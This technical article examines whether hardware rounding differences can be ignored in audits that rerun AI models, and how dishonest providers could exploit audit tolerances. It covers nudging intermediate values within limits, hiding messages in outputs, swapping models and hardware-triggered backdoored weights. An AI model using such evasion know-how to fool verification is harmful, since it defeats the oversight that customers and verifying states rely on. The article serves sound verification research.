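# Hardware rounding differences in audits of AI models: whether they can be ignored, and whether a provider can exploit them

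## How an audit reruns a model, and why honest runs disagree

In a recomputation audit, an auditor checks whether a provider, the party that runs an AI model and returns its outputs, ran the agreed model in the agreed way. The auditor reruns all or part of the computation and compares the results. Customers have reason to want such audits because they see only the answers, and a provider can save money by secretly running something cheaper. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) considers the weightier case of agreements between rival states to restrain AI development, under which each side would have to verify what the other's machines had computed.

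Two honest runs of the same model on the same input seldom give identical numbers, because different chips and programs round differently. Auditors therefore often accept any result within some tolerance of their own. Whether this is safe depends on how the honest differences arise and on what a dishonest provider could change without exceeding the tolerance.

### The audit, step by step

*TAO* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete audit of this kind. It begins with a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The commitment is a published cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters a single bit of them. The model's owner builds it as a tree of hashes, so they can later prove that one layer's weights belong to the committed model without supplying all the others. A second tree commits the owner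 to the sequence of operations.

A user then sends a request. The provider runs the model, returns the answer and posts another commitment, which ties together the model's fingerprints, the input, the output and a record of the device, software versions and number formats. The auditor has a limited period in which to rerun the request and compare the outputs. If they differ by no more than the tolerance, or if nobody checks, the answer stands and the provider gets paid. If they differ by more, the auditor can open a dispute. The parties then narrow their disagreement, round by round, to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which alone decides the verdict.

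TAO assumes that everyone can see the weights. In the scheme of *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider keeps them secret and publishes only their hash, which still binds the provider to one model. With each answer, the provider also commits to the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one). That takes about a kilobyte per token. Recording more of the computation soon requires much more storage. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that storing only the last layer's activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an output) would take 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 long queries to a 70-billion-parameter model.

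Hashes cannot also be used to compare the rerun with the original. Changing one bit changes the whole hash, so two honest runs that differ only in the last digit have unrelated hashes. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore has two tests. The auditor first checks that the recorded data matches its hashes exactly, since a stored copy should not change, and then checks that the recomputed numbers match the recorded ones within a tolerance that depends on the number format. A commitment also does not show that the recorded computation is valid. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a provider can commit to a record that contains invalid computation in the parts nobody checks.

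Most auditors lack the resources to check every record anyway. If a fraction p of a provider's records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya calculates that if a provider misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection. The formula assumes that a check never passes a false record, which may not hold when the check allows a tolerance.

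### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores a fractional number in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. This form has a sign, an exponent for the scale, and a mantissa for the digits. The computer rounds any result that needs more digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a decimal example with three significant digits, where 1230 + 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250.

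The same three-digit arithmetic shows why order matters. Take 1000, 4 and 4:

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1004 again, and the result is 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8, which fits. Then 1000 + 8 is 1008, and the result is 1010.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and one order can lose a term entirely. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. (65504 − 65504) + 1 equals 1, but 65504 + (−65504 + 1) equals 0, because the format cannot represent −65503 and rounds it to −65504.

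Neither order is a mistake, because the IEEE 754 standard, which nearly all modern processors follow, fixes the result of each single operation but leaves the sequence to the programmer. In its white paper on the standard, the chipmaker NVIDIA computes the same small dot product (multiply two lists pair by pair, then add up the products) one term at a time, as a tree of partial sums, and with a fused instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. All three methods comply with the standard, and their results can differ. The fused instruction alone can make a noticeable difference. With five significant digits, for example, 1.0008² − 1 comes to 0.0016006 with one rounding and 0.0016000 with two.

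Neural networks consist largely of such sums, many of them thousands of terms long. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. The squares of its 10,000 entries add up to exactly 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returns 0.99999994 and the later H100 returns 0.99999905. Just below 1, adjacent 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's result is one step too low and the H100's is sixteen steps too low. The results differ because the software selected a different multiplication program for each chip, and the two programs grouped the intermediate sums differently.

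### What changes the reduction order

The order in which the terms of a long sum are added, called its reduction order, is partly fixed in the chip. Recent NVIDIA GPUs, the processors that run many large models, do most of their matrix arithmetic in tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply and add a block of numbers at once. According to Cankaya, the A100's circuit adds eight products to a running total together, aligning them all to the largest and dropping any bits outside a 26-bit window. Other GPU generations group and truncate the numbers differently, and no software setting changes what happens within a single tensor-core instruction. The chips also use built-in tables to compute exponentials and square roots, so even operations without a long sum can vary slightly between generations.

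Software determines everything above that level. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. NVIDIA's libraries contain many kernels for matrix multiplication and select one based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on three chips with identical software. The A100 and L40S gave different results on all seven, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. Where two chips gave different results, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, though never by more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Where the results matched, the library had happened to select the same kernel for both chips.

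An auditor who uses the same chip as the provider can still get different results if their software versions differ. Cankaya moved an A100 from version 11.8 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, to version 12.1 and found that the model's internal values shifted by 1–5%. Going from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms (*Numerical accuracy*, 2021), and NVIDIA gives a similar warning about its matrix routines.

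Batch size is harder for an auditor to find out. A server groups requests that arrive together and processes them as one batch, and the best way to divide the work among a GPU's cores depends on the number of requests. With many requests, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but with few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. *CoRun* (2026) gives an example in which changing the batch size changes how a row of four numbers is grouped into partial sums, although the numbers stay the same. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a large matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs exaggerate the effect (each output adds 4,096 products, some near a million in size, which mostly cancel), but the cause also occurs in ordinary use. The effect depends on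 the number of other requests, not their content. In Cankaya's tests, replacing the text of the neighbouring requests never changed a result.

The audit itself adds a difference of the same kind. A language model writes one token at a time, each in its own pass through the network. An auditor who already has the full answer can check it much faster by feeding it through in a single pass, as Ong and colleagues do. But this changes the shapes of the matrices and may change which kernels are used, so the auditor's numbers can differ from the provider's even on the same machine.

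Large models often need several GPUs, and the way the work is split determines whether the output can change. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) distinguish the cases in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. If each GPU holds different layers and passes its results to the next, each sum is still computed on one GPU and the output stays the same. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share each layer. Some layers are split by output, so each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the results, which also changes nothing. Other layers split each sum across the GPUs, which changes how the additions are grouped. One GPU adding four products might compute ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, while two GPUs compute p₁ + p₂ and p₃ + p₄ separately and then add the two results. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and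 got different outputs from all four arrangements.

Cankaya ranks number format and quantisation (storing weights or activations in fewer bits) as the largest of these causes, followed by the program used for the attention layers and then the chip model. Batch size and the number of GPUs rank lower.

### Random variation and repeatable variation

Some papers treat all these differences as random noise. Yao and colleagues write that even repeated runs on one GPU can differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Atomic addition can produce such randomness, because many cores add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. Two runs of the same program can then give different answers, and an auditor could not predict which answer to expect from any record of the setup.

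Thinking Machines disputes that this explains much about language models. It multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. The computation that produces an answer typically contains no atomic additions, though this does not hold for training. Answers vary because the batch size changes with the load on the server, and a user cannot see the batch size. Cankaya reached the same conclusion on a wider range of models. When the chip model, software, quantisation, division among GPUs and batch size were all fixed, repeated runs matched exactly, even on different physical cards rented from different companies. The exceptions came from certain kernels for integer-quantised weights, which did use atomic additions. On this evidence, most of the variation an auditor sees in a model's answers is repeatable and looks random only to someone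 who does not know the setup.

*Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, a 2026 post about NVIDIA's library for sums and similar operations, lists three settings. One guarantees nothing, the default guarantees the same result on every run on the same GPU, and the strictest guarantees the same result on different GPUs. The default doesn't guarantee that an auditor using another GPU will match the provider's result. But when the variation depends on the setup, an auditor who knows enough about how the provider ran the model may still be able to replay the run exactly.

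### float32 and bfloat16

How much a change of order matters depends on the number format. The 32-bit format float32 keeps 23 bits of mantissa, while the 16-bit format bfloat16, common in serving language models because it halves the memory, keeps 7. Both have 8 exponent bits and so cover the same range of sizes, but bfloat16 values are spaced much further apart. The usual measure of precision is the unit roundoff u, the largest relative error of one rounding. It is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in float32 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in bfloat16, which is 65,536 times as large. Float32 stores 1.00012 with an error in the eighth decimal place, while bfloat16 rounds it to 1.

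A sum from Yuan and colleagues shows how the order of addition can change the result. It adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078125, so a total between 1 and the halfway point of about 1.0039 rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total above the halfway point, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In float32, the two orders give the same result.

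In practice, kernels commonly mix formats, adding in float32 and rounding to bfloat16 when they store the result for the next step. This rounding removes most small differences between two runs but occasionally magnifies one. Totals of 1.0039061 and 1.0039064 differ by less than a millionth, but they lie on either side of the halfway point between two adjacent bfloat16 values, so one run passes 1 to the next layer and the other passes 1.0078125.

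### False alarms and missed changes

A tolerance is the largest gap between the provider's and the auditor's numbers that the audit accepts. Any tolerance risks a false alarm, in which the audit flags an honest provider, or a missed change, in which it passes a dishonest one. Suppose the auditor computes the norm of the 0.01 matrix on an A100 and the provider honestly uses an H100. Their results differ by about 0.0000009. A tolerance of 0.0000005 would flag the provider because it used a newer chip. A tolerance of 0.00001 would pass the honest result, but it would also pass a provider on an A100 who had deliberately shifted the result by ten times the honest gap.

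An audit has to tolerate larger differences when a model runs in a coarser number format. Ong and colleagues set their tolerances after measuring how much honest runs differ. One of their tests compares the mantissas of the largest activations wherever the exponents agree. In float32, the test accepts an average difference of up to 256 steps, which is less than 0.004% of a number's value. In bfloat16 it accepts only 10 steps, but the steps are much larger, so 10 of them make up 4% to 8% of the value.

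The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If each check has one chance in a thousand of flagging an honest provider, and the checks are independent, the provider faces a 96% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,200 checks. The same calculation applies to catching a provider who falsifies one record in a thousand. But the checks may well not be independent, because a provider whose setup the auditor never measured could fail repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

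The rate of false alarms is easier to estimate than the rate of missed changes. An auditor can estimate false alarms by running the agreed model on every setup it is willing to accept. The rate of missed changes depends on which changes a provider makes, and a provider who knows the tolerance will choose changes that stay within it. Badash and colleagues raise this objection to treating hardware differences as small enough to ignore. Ignoring them may be safe for ordinary workloads, but that doesn't show it is safe when a provider is trying to exploit them.

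### Three kinds of misconduct

How much a provider can exploit a tolerance depends on what it is trying to do. Yao and colleagues consider a provider that alters the computation while it runs. It starts from the committed weights, knows the tolerances, and adds small amounts to intermediate values to change the final answer while keeping every value within its limit. The commitments prevent it from altering the weights or the sequence of operations, so it can only make changes that fit within the tolerances. Cankaya worries about a provider with other aims, such as hiding messages in its outputs, or slipping unreported requests into a batch and passing off the numerical traces as rounding.

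A provider might instead serve a different model. Ong and colleagues list changes that a provider might be tempted to make for commercial reasons, including lower precision, pruned or merged weights, and compression of the stored values that a model reuses from one token to the next. They also list a hidden change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. This leaves the weights alone, but the user still doesn't get what was agreed. A commitment does not prevent any of this, because a provider can publish the fingerprint of one model and run another. Only the rerun can expose such changes. It has a fairly good chance of catching crude ones, since a swapped model or undeclared quantisation typically changes the numbers much more than rounding does.

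The remaining possibility is to supply weights that behave differently on different hardware. Möller and colleagues showed with image classifiers that an attacker who controls the weights can make a model answer a chosen input one way on one chip and another way on a second chip, while behaving almost normally otherwise. For that input, the margin (the gap between the highest logit and the next) is so narrow that ordinary rounding decides the answer. The attacker may be the provider, or someone further up the supply chain from whom the provider got the model in good faith. Either way, the provider committed to the tampered weights, so they match the commitment, and nobody interferes with the computation while it runs. An auditor on the second chip may find every number within tolerance but a different final answer, which can also happen with a near-tie that nobody engineered.

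## The case for ignoring the differences in ordinary use

Rounding differences can arguably be ignored in ordinary use because they are tiny and models tolerate noise. Yao and colleagues write that neural networks are inherently robust to small rounding differences, and that what a user sees rarely depends on two runs matching bit for bit. Many services also choose each token partly at random, so a little extra variation may seem harmless. Thinking Machines rejects this last argument as an excuse for not finding out where the differences come from.

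Badash and colleagues say that Ong and colleagues rely on the claim that hardware differences are small enough to ignore. This is a little unfair, because Ong and colleagues set tolerances to cover the differences and warned that even seemingly negligible ones can build up into meaningful changes in the output. But their audit, TOPLOC, does depend on the differences between honest providers staying small, and it has been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a language model with help from untrusted computers, whose owners were rewarded for work that passed the TOPLOC check and penalized for work that failed.

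The argument runs together three claims:

- The numbers barely move between honest runs.
- The outputs barely change, so the user gets the same answer.
- The audit's verdict stays the same, so the auditor still passes honest providers and catches dishonest ones.

A tiny numerical difference can lead to a completely different answer, and an audit can reach the right verdict even when two honestly performed runs produce different text.

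### How far the numbers move

Ong and colleagues compared the activations from generating an answer with those from checking it, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers, they took the 128 largest activations in the last layer. The exponents matched in 99.5% of these 256,000 numbers. Across all 4,096 activations, 91.5% matched, and about 16,000 of the 8.2 million numbers had exponents that differed by 100 or more. Such a large difference usually means that the terms of a sum almost cancelled, leaving exactly zero in one run and a tiny remainder in the other, so the absolute error is negligible even though the relative error is enormous.

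The final probabilities are also fairly steady, at least in dense models, where every token passes through the same weights. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of a model's chosen token varied across GPU setups, for as long as the runs produced the same text. The standard deviation was typically between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points in bfloat16. It was below 0.1 percentage points in float16, another 16-bit format that keeps 10 bits of mantissa instead of 7.

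### When a token flips

Under greedy decoding, a model always chooses the token with the highest logit. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state exactly when a second run will choose a different one. If token A leads in the first run, another token B overtakes it when

(change in B's logit) − (change in A's logit) > (A's logit) − (B's logit).

The right-hand side is A's original lead. Rounding that raises both logits equally has no effect, however large it is.

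Suppose the logits lie between 8 and 16, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart. In the second run, A's logit is one step lower and B's is one step higher, so A's lead shrinks by 0.125.

| | First run | Second run | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | A 14.0000, B 10.0000 | A 13.9375, B 10.0625 | A both times |
| Narrow margin | A 14.0000, B 13.9375 | A 13.9375, B 14.0000 | A, then B |

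In both rows, rounding cuts A's lead over B by 0.125 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A lead of 4 nats makes A about 55 times as likely as B (e⁴), so the cut leaves A far ahead. But when the lead is only 0.0625 nats, A is just 6% likelier, and the same cut is enough to make B more likely.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model's most likely word changed between two runs of the same question. In one bfloat16 run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words in the first run works out to 0.125 nats, a single bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

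Cooper and colleagues measured how common such narrow margins are at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, which is far too large for rounding to reverse. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and switching GPUs shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 nats in bfloat16. Exact ties also occur, because bfloat16 logits can take so few values. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found ties at a median of 1.16% of steps across combinations of model and text.

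These figures let us estimate how often answers change. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, where Cooper and colleagues put ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. Only half of the shifts narrow the margin, so the chance p that a given token flips is about ρ × shift / 2. With ρ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, p is about 0.3%. The chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L, or 27% for 100 tokens and 96% for 1,000.

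This simplified calculation uses one typical shift. Cooper and colleagues average over all the shifts they measured, and their predicted rates are a median of 1.5 times the observed ones. The simplified calculation still explains how people can disagree about whether predictions change, since hardly any tokens flip but most long answers contain at least one that does.

Doing the arithmetic in float32 cuts the median shift to about 0.00002 nats and the chance of a flip in 1,000 tokens to about 0.1%. Making the noise ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer, so higher precision reduces the chance of a flip but doesn't bring it to zero.

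### From one token to a different answer

A language model uses the tokens it has already produced to generate the next one. If a rounding difference changes one token, the two runs continue from different texts, and their later differences can be far larger than any rounding error.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless. The 8 "New York City" runs can account for at most 8 of the distinct answers, so at least 72 came from the other 992 runs, which diverged later. When Thinking Machines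 switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, so rounding alone had caused the differences.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such changes affect the correctness of an answer. They used two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated this in bfloat16, float16 and float32. The tasks were the 30 problems of AIME 2024 (a hard mathematics competition), the 500 problems of MATH500, and three sets of programming problems.

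| Model | MATH500 problems with differing answers, bfloat16 | The same, float32 | Standard deviation of AIME accuracy, bfloat16 | Standard deviation of AIME answer length, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 99.6% | 5.8% | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 6.0% | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 1.8% | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |
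| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 9.2% | 1.92 points | 119 tokens |

The largest figures, which the paper's abstract describes as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length, are standard deviations, so the full range is wider. On the six setups with A100s, the first model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in bfloat16, and 13 every time in float32. On AIME, float32 removed the variation in accuracy and length for all four models, but on the hardest programming set, up to 30% of problems still got differing answers.

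Reasoning models vary more, partly because their two leading tokens are often close in probability, as with "know" and "have", and partly because their answers have many more tokens at which a flip can occur. Yuan and colleagues also allowed the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the chat models only 2,048, which limited how much the chat models' answers could differ in length. Runs also tend to split early. On AIME, the first reasoning model's runs split after an average of 46 tokens in bfloat16 and 430 in float16. In bfloat16, nearly all of the working therefore came after the split. A different word at the split can lead to a different method, which may be longer or shorter and may give a different result.

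Results are similar on newer chips and models. Cooper and colleagues compared the A100, L40S and H100 on three models, including Qwen3-4B, with identical software. In bfloat16, the output text differed between at least one pair of chips on 31% to 100% of problems, with a median of about 85%. In float32, the share never exceeded 0.51%.

They also found a source of disagreement unrelated to rounding. One model's standard prompt includes the date, so tests that ran past midnight compared answers to different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of answers differ where they would otherwise have matched. An auditor who reruns a request the next day could make the same mistake.

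### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including the one in the Feynman test, have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If the router picks eight experts and the eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores, rounding can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. A small change in the layer's input can therefore produce a large change in its output, so even the claim that rounding barely changes the numbers is doubtful for these models.

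Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, used Qwen3-30B-A3B to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with a program built for answering, then fed the answers through a program built for training. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The average gap between the two programs' token probabilities, measured by KL divergence (zero for identical distributions), was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model of 8 billion parameters. Making the training program reuse the answering program's choice of experts cut the gap to 0.00075, so most of the excess over the dense model came from the routers. These two programs probably differ more than two setups for serving the same model would.

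In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change. They ran the same model with some experts on a GPU and the rest on the CPU, then moved the experts of 12 layers to the GPU. Only 5 of 56 mathematics answers stayed the same, whereas restarting the program without moving anything reproduced all 56. An honest provider might not notice such a change, because the software places the experts according to how much GPU memory is free when it starts. When another process held 4 gigabytes of that memory, only 3 of 16 answers stayed the same.

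Gu and colleagues also introduced rounding-sized errors into some experts and found that 15.8% of routing decisions changed. Running the router in float32 reduced this only to 13.5%, because its inputs still differed.

Most of these swaps probably do little damage. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tried 32 alternative selections of experts in the last such layer of the same model. Every selection gave the next token a very high probability when the model was confident of it, but the selection made a substantial difference when the model was uncertain. The swaps therefore matter most where a token is already liable to flip.

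### Why average scores can stay steady

Someone who compares the benchmark scores of two runs may see no difference even when results on individual problems changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that out of n problems, b are answered correctly only in the first run and c only in the second. The score changes by (c − b)/n, but the share of problems whose result changed is (b + c)/n.

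Du and colleagues give a clear example, though they compared two number formats, bfloat16 and float16, on one GPU rather than comparing hardware. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16, although 19 individual results changed, with 9 right only in bfloat16 and 10 right only in float16. Llama-3.2-3B was more accurate, scoring 66%, and only 2% of its results changed.

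The changes cancel more fully on larger tests. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the net change has a standard deviation of √(b + c) problems. For 19 changes in 100 problems, that is 4.4 percentage points. At the same rate, 10,000 problems would produce 1,900 changes and a standard deviation of only 0.44 points. This is one reason AIME scores vary so much, because the test has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. The reasoning model whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME had a standard deviation of 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

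Averaging many attempts at each problem has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues also tested that model on AIME while letting it choose its tokens partly at random. Across six setups, its average score in bfloat16 ranged from 53.1% to 56.9% with 16 attempts at each problem, and from 54.2% to 55.2% with 64.

Many flips also don't change the result. Replacing "the" with "that" seldom changes a solution, and two programs with different text can do the same thing. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both formats, the text matched for only 26.2% of problems, but the outcome of running the program matched for 97.6%. A researcher measuring how good a model is can therefore often ignore rounding, given enough problems or attempts. But an auditor usually has to judge one particular answer, and a stable average is little help with that.

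### What the auditor compares

Whether rounding differences change an audit's verdict depends on how the auditor compares outputs. An auditor who generates a fresh answer and compares the text would flag most honest providers in Cooper and colleagues' tests. Checking the provider's own answer in one pass, as TOPLOC does, prevents one changed token from altering the text after it, because both computations use the same text at every position. If rounding flips the model's top choice at one token, the check shows a narrow margin between the leading candidates there, and the rest of the answer can still be compared.

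In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC passed every honest run and caught every changed model and prompt. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the tolerances after examining the errors in those same runs. The tests also don't show how often rerouted experts would cause false alarms, because all the models were dense. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an auditor can demand equality if the hardware and software are fixed and the kernels are deterministic, but that auditors will probably need some tolerance when providers may use a range of setups.

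### Chosen inputs and chosen weights

All these measurements used ordinary prompts, and weights that nobody had designed to exploit rounding. If 2,000 random prompts produce no false alarm, an auditor can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.15%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. Ong and colleagues point out that a customer could make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that cause severe cancellation early in the computation. They also expect slight changes to a prompt, or a small amount of extra training, to be much harder to detect than the changes they tested.

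There is a precedent from audits of training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that errors from nondeterminism leave proof of learning, an earlier scheme for showing that a developer trained a model, open to forgery.

The estimate of how often tokens flip has the same limitation. It assumes that the margin and the rounding shift are independent, which is reasonable when nobody has tampered with the computation, because a chip's rounding has no connection with which tokens are close. But a provider that tampers with the computation can check the margins first. At the rate Cooper and colleagues measured, a 1,000-token answer has about ten positions with a margin below 0.1 nats, and the provider can choose the one where a different token would matter most, such as a digit in a sum of money. Someone who controls the prompt or the weights can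 also create a near-tie at a position of their choosing, however rare near-ties are in ordinary text.

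## What rounding theory can guarantee

Numerical analysts can derive a bound on rounding differences from the arithmetic, without measuring them, that holds for every input and every order of addition. An auditor who used such a bound as the tolerance would never flag an honest provider. But the bound must also be tight enough to catch a dishonest provider, and it must apply to the arithmetic the provider's machine actually performs.

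### The worst case for one sum

The theory starts from a standard model of a single operation. If ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, the computer returns

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here fl(x ∘ y) is the rounded result, δ is the relative error of that one rounding, and u is the unit roundoff. For example, rounding 1253.4 to three significant digits gives 1250, so δ is about −0.27%. The model applies when the computer rounds to the nearest representable number and the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format.

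Yao and colleagues extend this to a long sum by following each term through the additions. With three terms, added from left to right, the computer returns

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂) = x₁(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + x₂(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + x₃(1 + δ₂).

Each term picks up one factor of (1 + δ) for every addition it passes through. In a sum of n terms, that is at most n − 1 factors. The product of k factors is largest when every δ equals u, which gives (1 + u)ᵏ. This is at most 1/(1 − u)ᵏ, and (1 − u)ᵏ is at least 1 − ku, so the product exceeds 1 by at most

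γₖ = 1/(1 − ku) − 1 = ku/(1 − ku), provided that ku < 1.

It can't fall below 1 by more than that either. Adding up the errors of all the terms gives the bound:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ₋₁ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

Each term goes through at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order, so the bound holds for every chip and kernel that follows the rounding model. Two honestly computed results each lie within the bound of the exact sum, so they differ by at most twice the bound.

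For 4,096 terms in float32, γ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the error is at most about 0.024% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. That sum can be much larger than the answer. If each term has an absolute value of about 1, the error bound is also about 1. This is negligible when the terms are all positive and add up to about 4,096, but it is half the answer when positive and negative terms nearly cancel and leave 2.

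### The same sum in bfloat16

In bfloat16, u is 2⁻⁸, so ku for 4,096 terms is about 16. The formula then gives 16/(1 − 16), or about −1.07, which is meaningless as a limit on the size of an error. The condition ku < 1 fails for any bfloat16 sum of more than 256 terms. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) avoids the division by using (1 + u)ᵏ − 1, which is valid for any k. For 4,096 terms, this gives a limit of about 8.6 million times the sum of the absolute values, which is too large to be useful.

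Real sums go wrong in bfloat16 too. Suppose a program adds 4,096 ones, one at a time. When the total reaches 256, the next number bfloat16 can represent is 258. Adding 1 gives 257, which is exactly halfway, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. The total then stays at 256 for all the remaining additions. Adding the ones in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 4,096.

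Kernels usually avoid this by keeping the running total in float32 and rounding to bfloat16 only when they store it. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for accumulating in high precision. Low precision can cause overflow or excessive rounding error, and most specialised chips can accumulate in high precision with little or no loss of speed. If the 4,096 terms all have the same sign, the float32 additions contribute an error of at most 0.024%, and the final rounding to bfloat16 contributes at most 0.4%.

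Some tensor cores drop the surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, and each truncation can lose almost 2u instead of u. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, tested an A100 and a newer RTX PRO 6000 and found that matrix products were biased towards zero on both. Shi's formula for truncating hardware gives a bound of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ for 4,096 products on an A100, about 2.5 times the textbook figure. An auditor who uses the textbook formula for such a chip loses the guarantee against false alarms.

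### Treating the errors as random

The worst case requires every rounding to push the total in the same direction by the largest possible amount, but usually some push it up and others down. In 2019, the mathematicians Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary derived a much tighter bound by treating the errors as independent random variables that average zero. The total error then behaves like a random walk, and its likely size grows with √k instead of k.

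Yao and colleagues use a bound that treats rounding errors as random and comes to about 4u√k. For 4,096 terms in float32, this is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the absolute values, 16 times tighter than the worst case. In bfloat16, the full formula behind this approximation gives about 1.9 times the sum of the absolute values, so the bound is too loose to be useful for low-precision accumulation.

The 4 in this formula is a safety factor, usually written λ. Yao and colleagues put the chance that the error exceeds the bound at no more than 0.07%. But Shi states Higham and Mary's theorem with a failure probability n times as large, because each of the n terms has its own product of rounding factors and all of them must stay within the limit. On that version, λ = 4 guarantees nothing for 4,096 terms. Raising λ to 5.7 avoids the disagreement, since it limits the chance to 0.07% even on Shi's version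 and widens the bound only to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

A more serious problem is that the probabilistic bounds treat rounding errors as random. Rounding errors mostly repeat from run to run, so the probability does not describe how often a rerun would pass, and an honest provider whose result falls outside the bound may fail every time. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, acknowledge an old objection that rounding errors do not behave like random variables. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls the assumption that errors are independent "useful (if not always realistic)". Later theorems assume only that each error averages zero given the errors before it. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also allows for errors biased in one direction, but the analyst must then model that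 bias explicitly.

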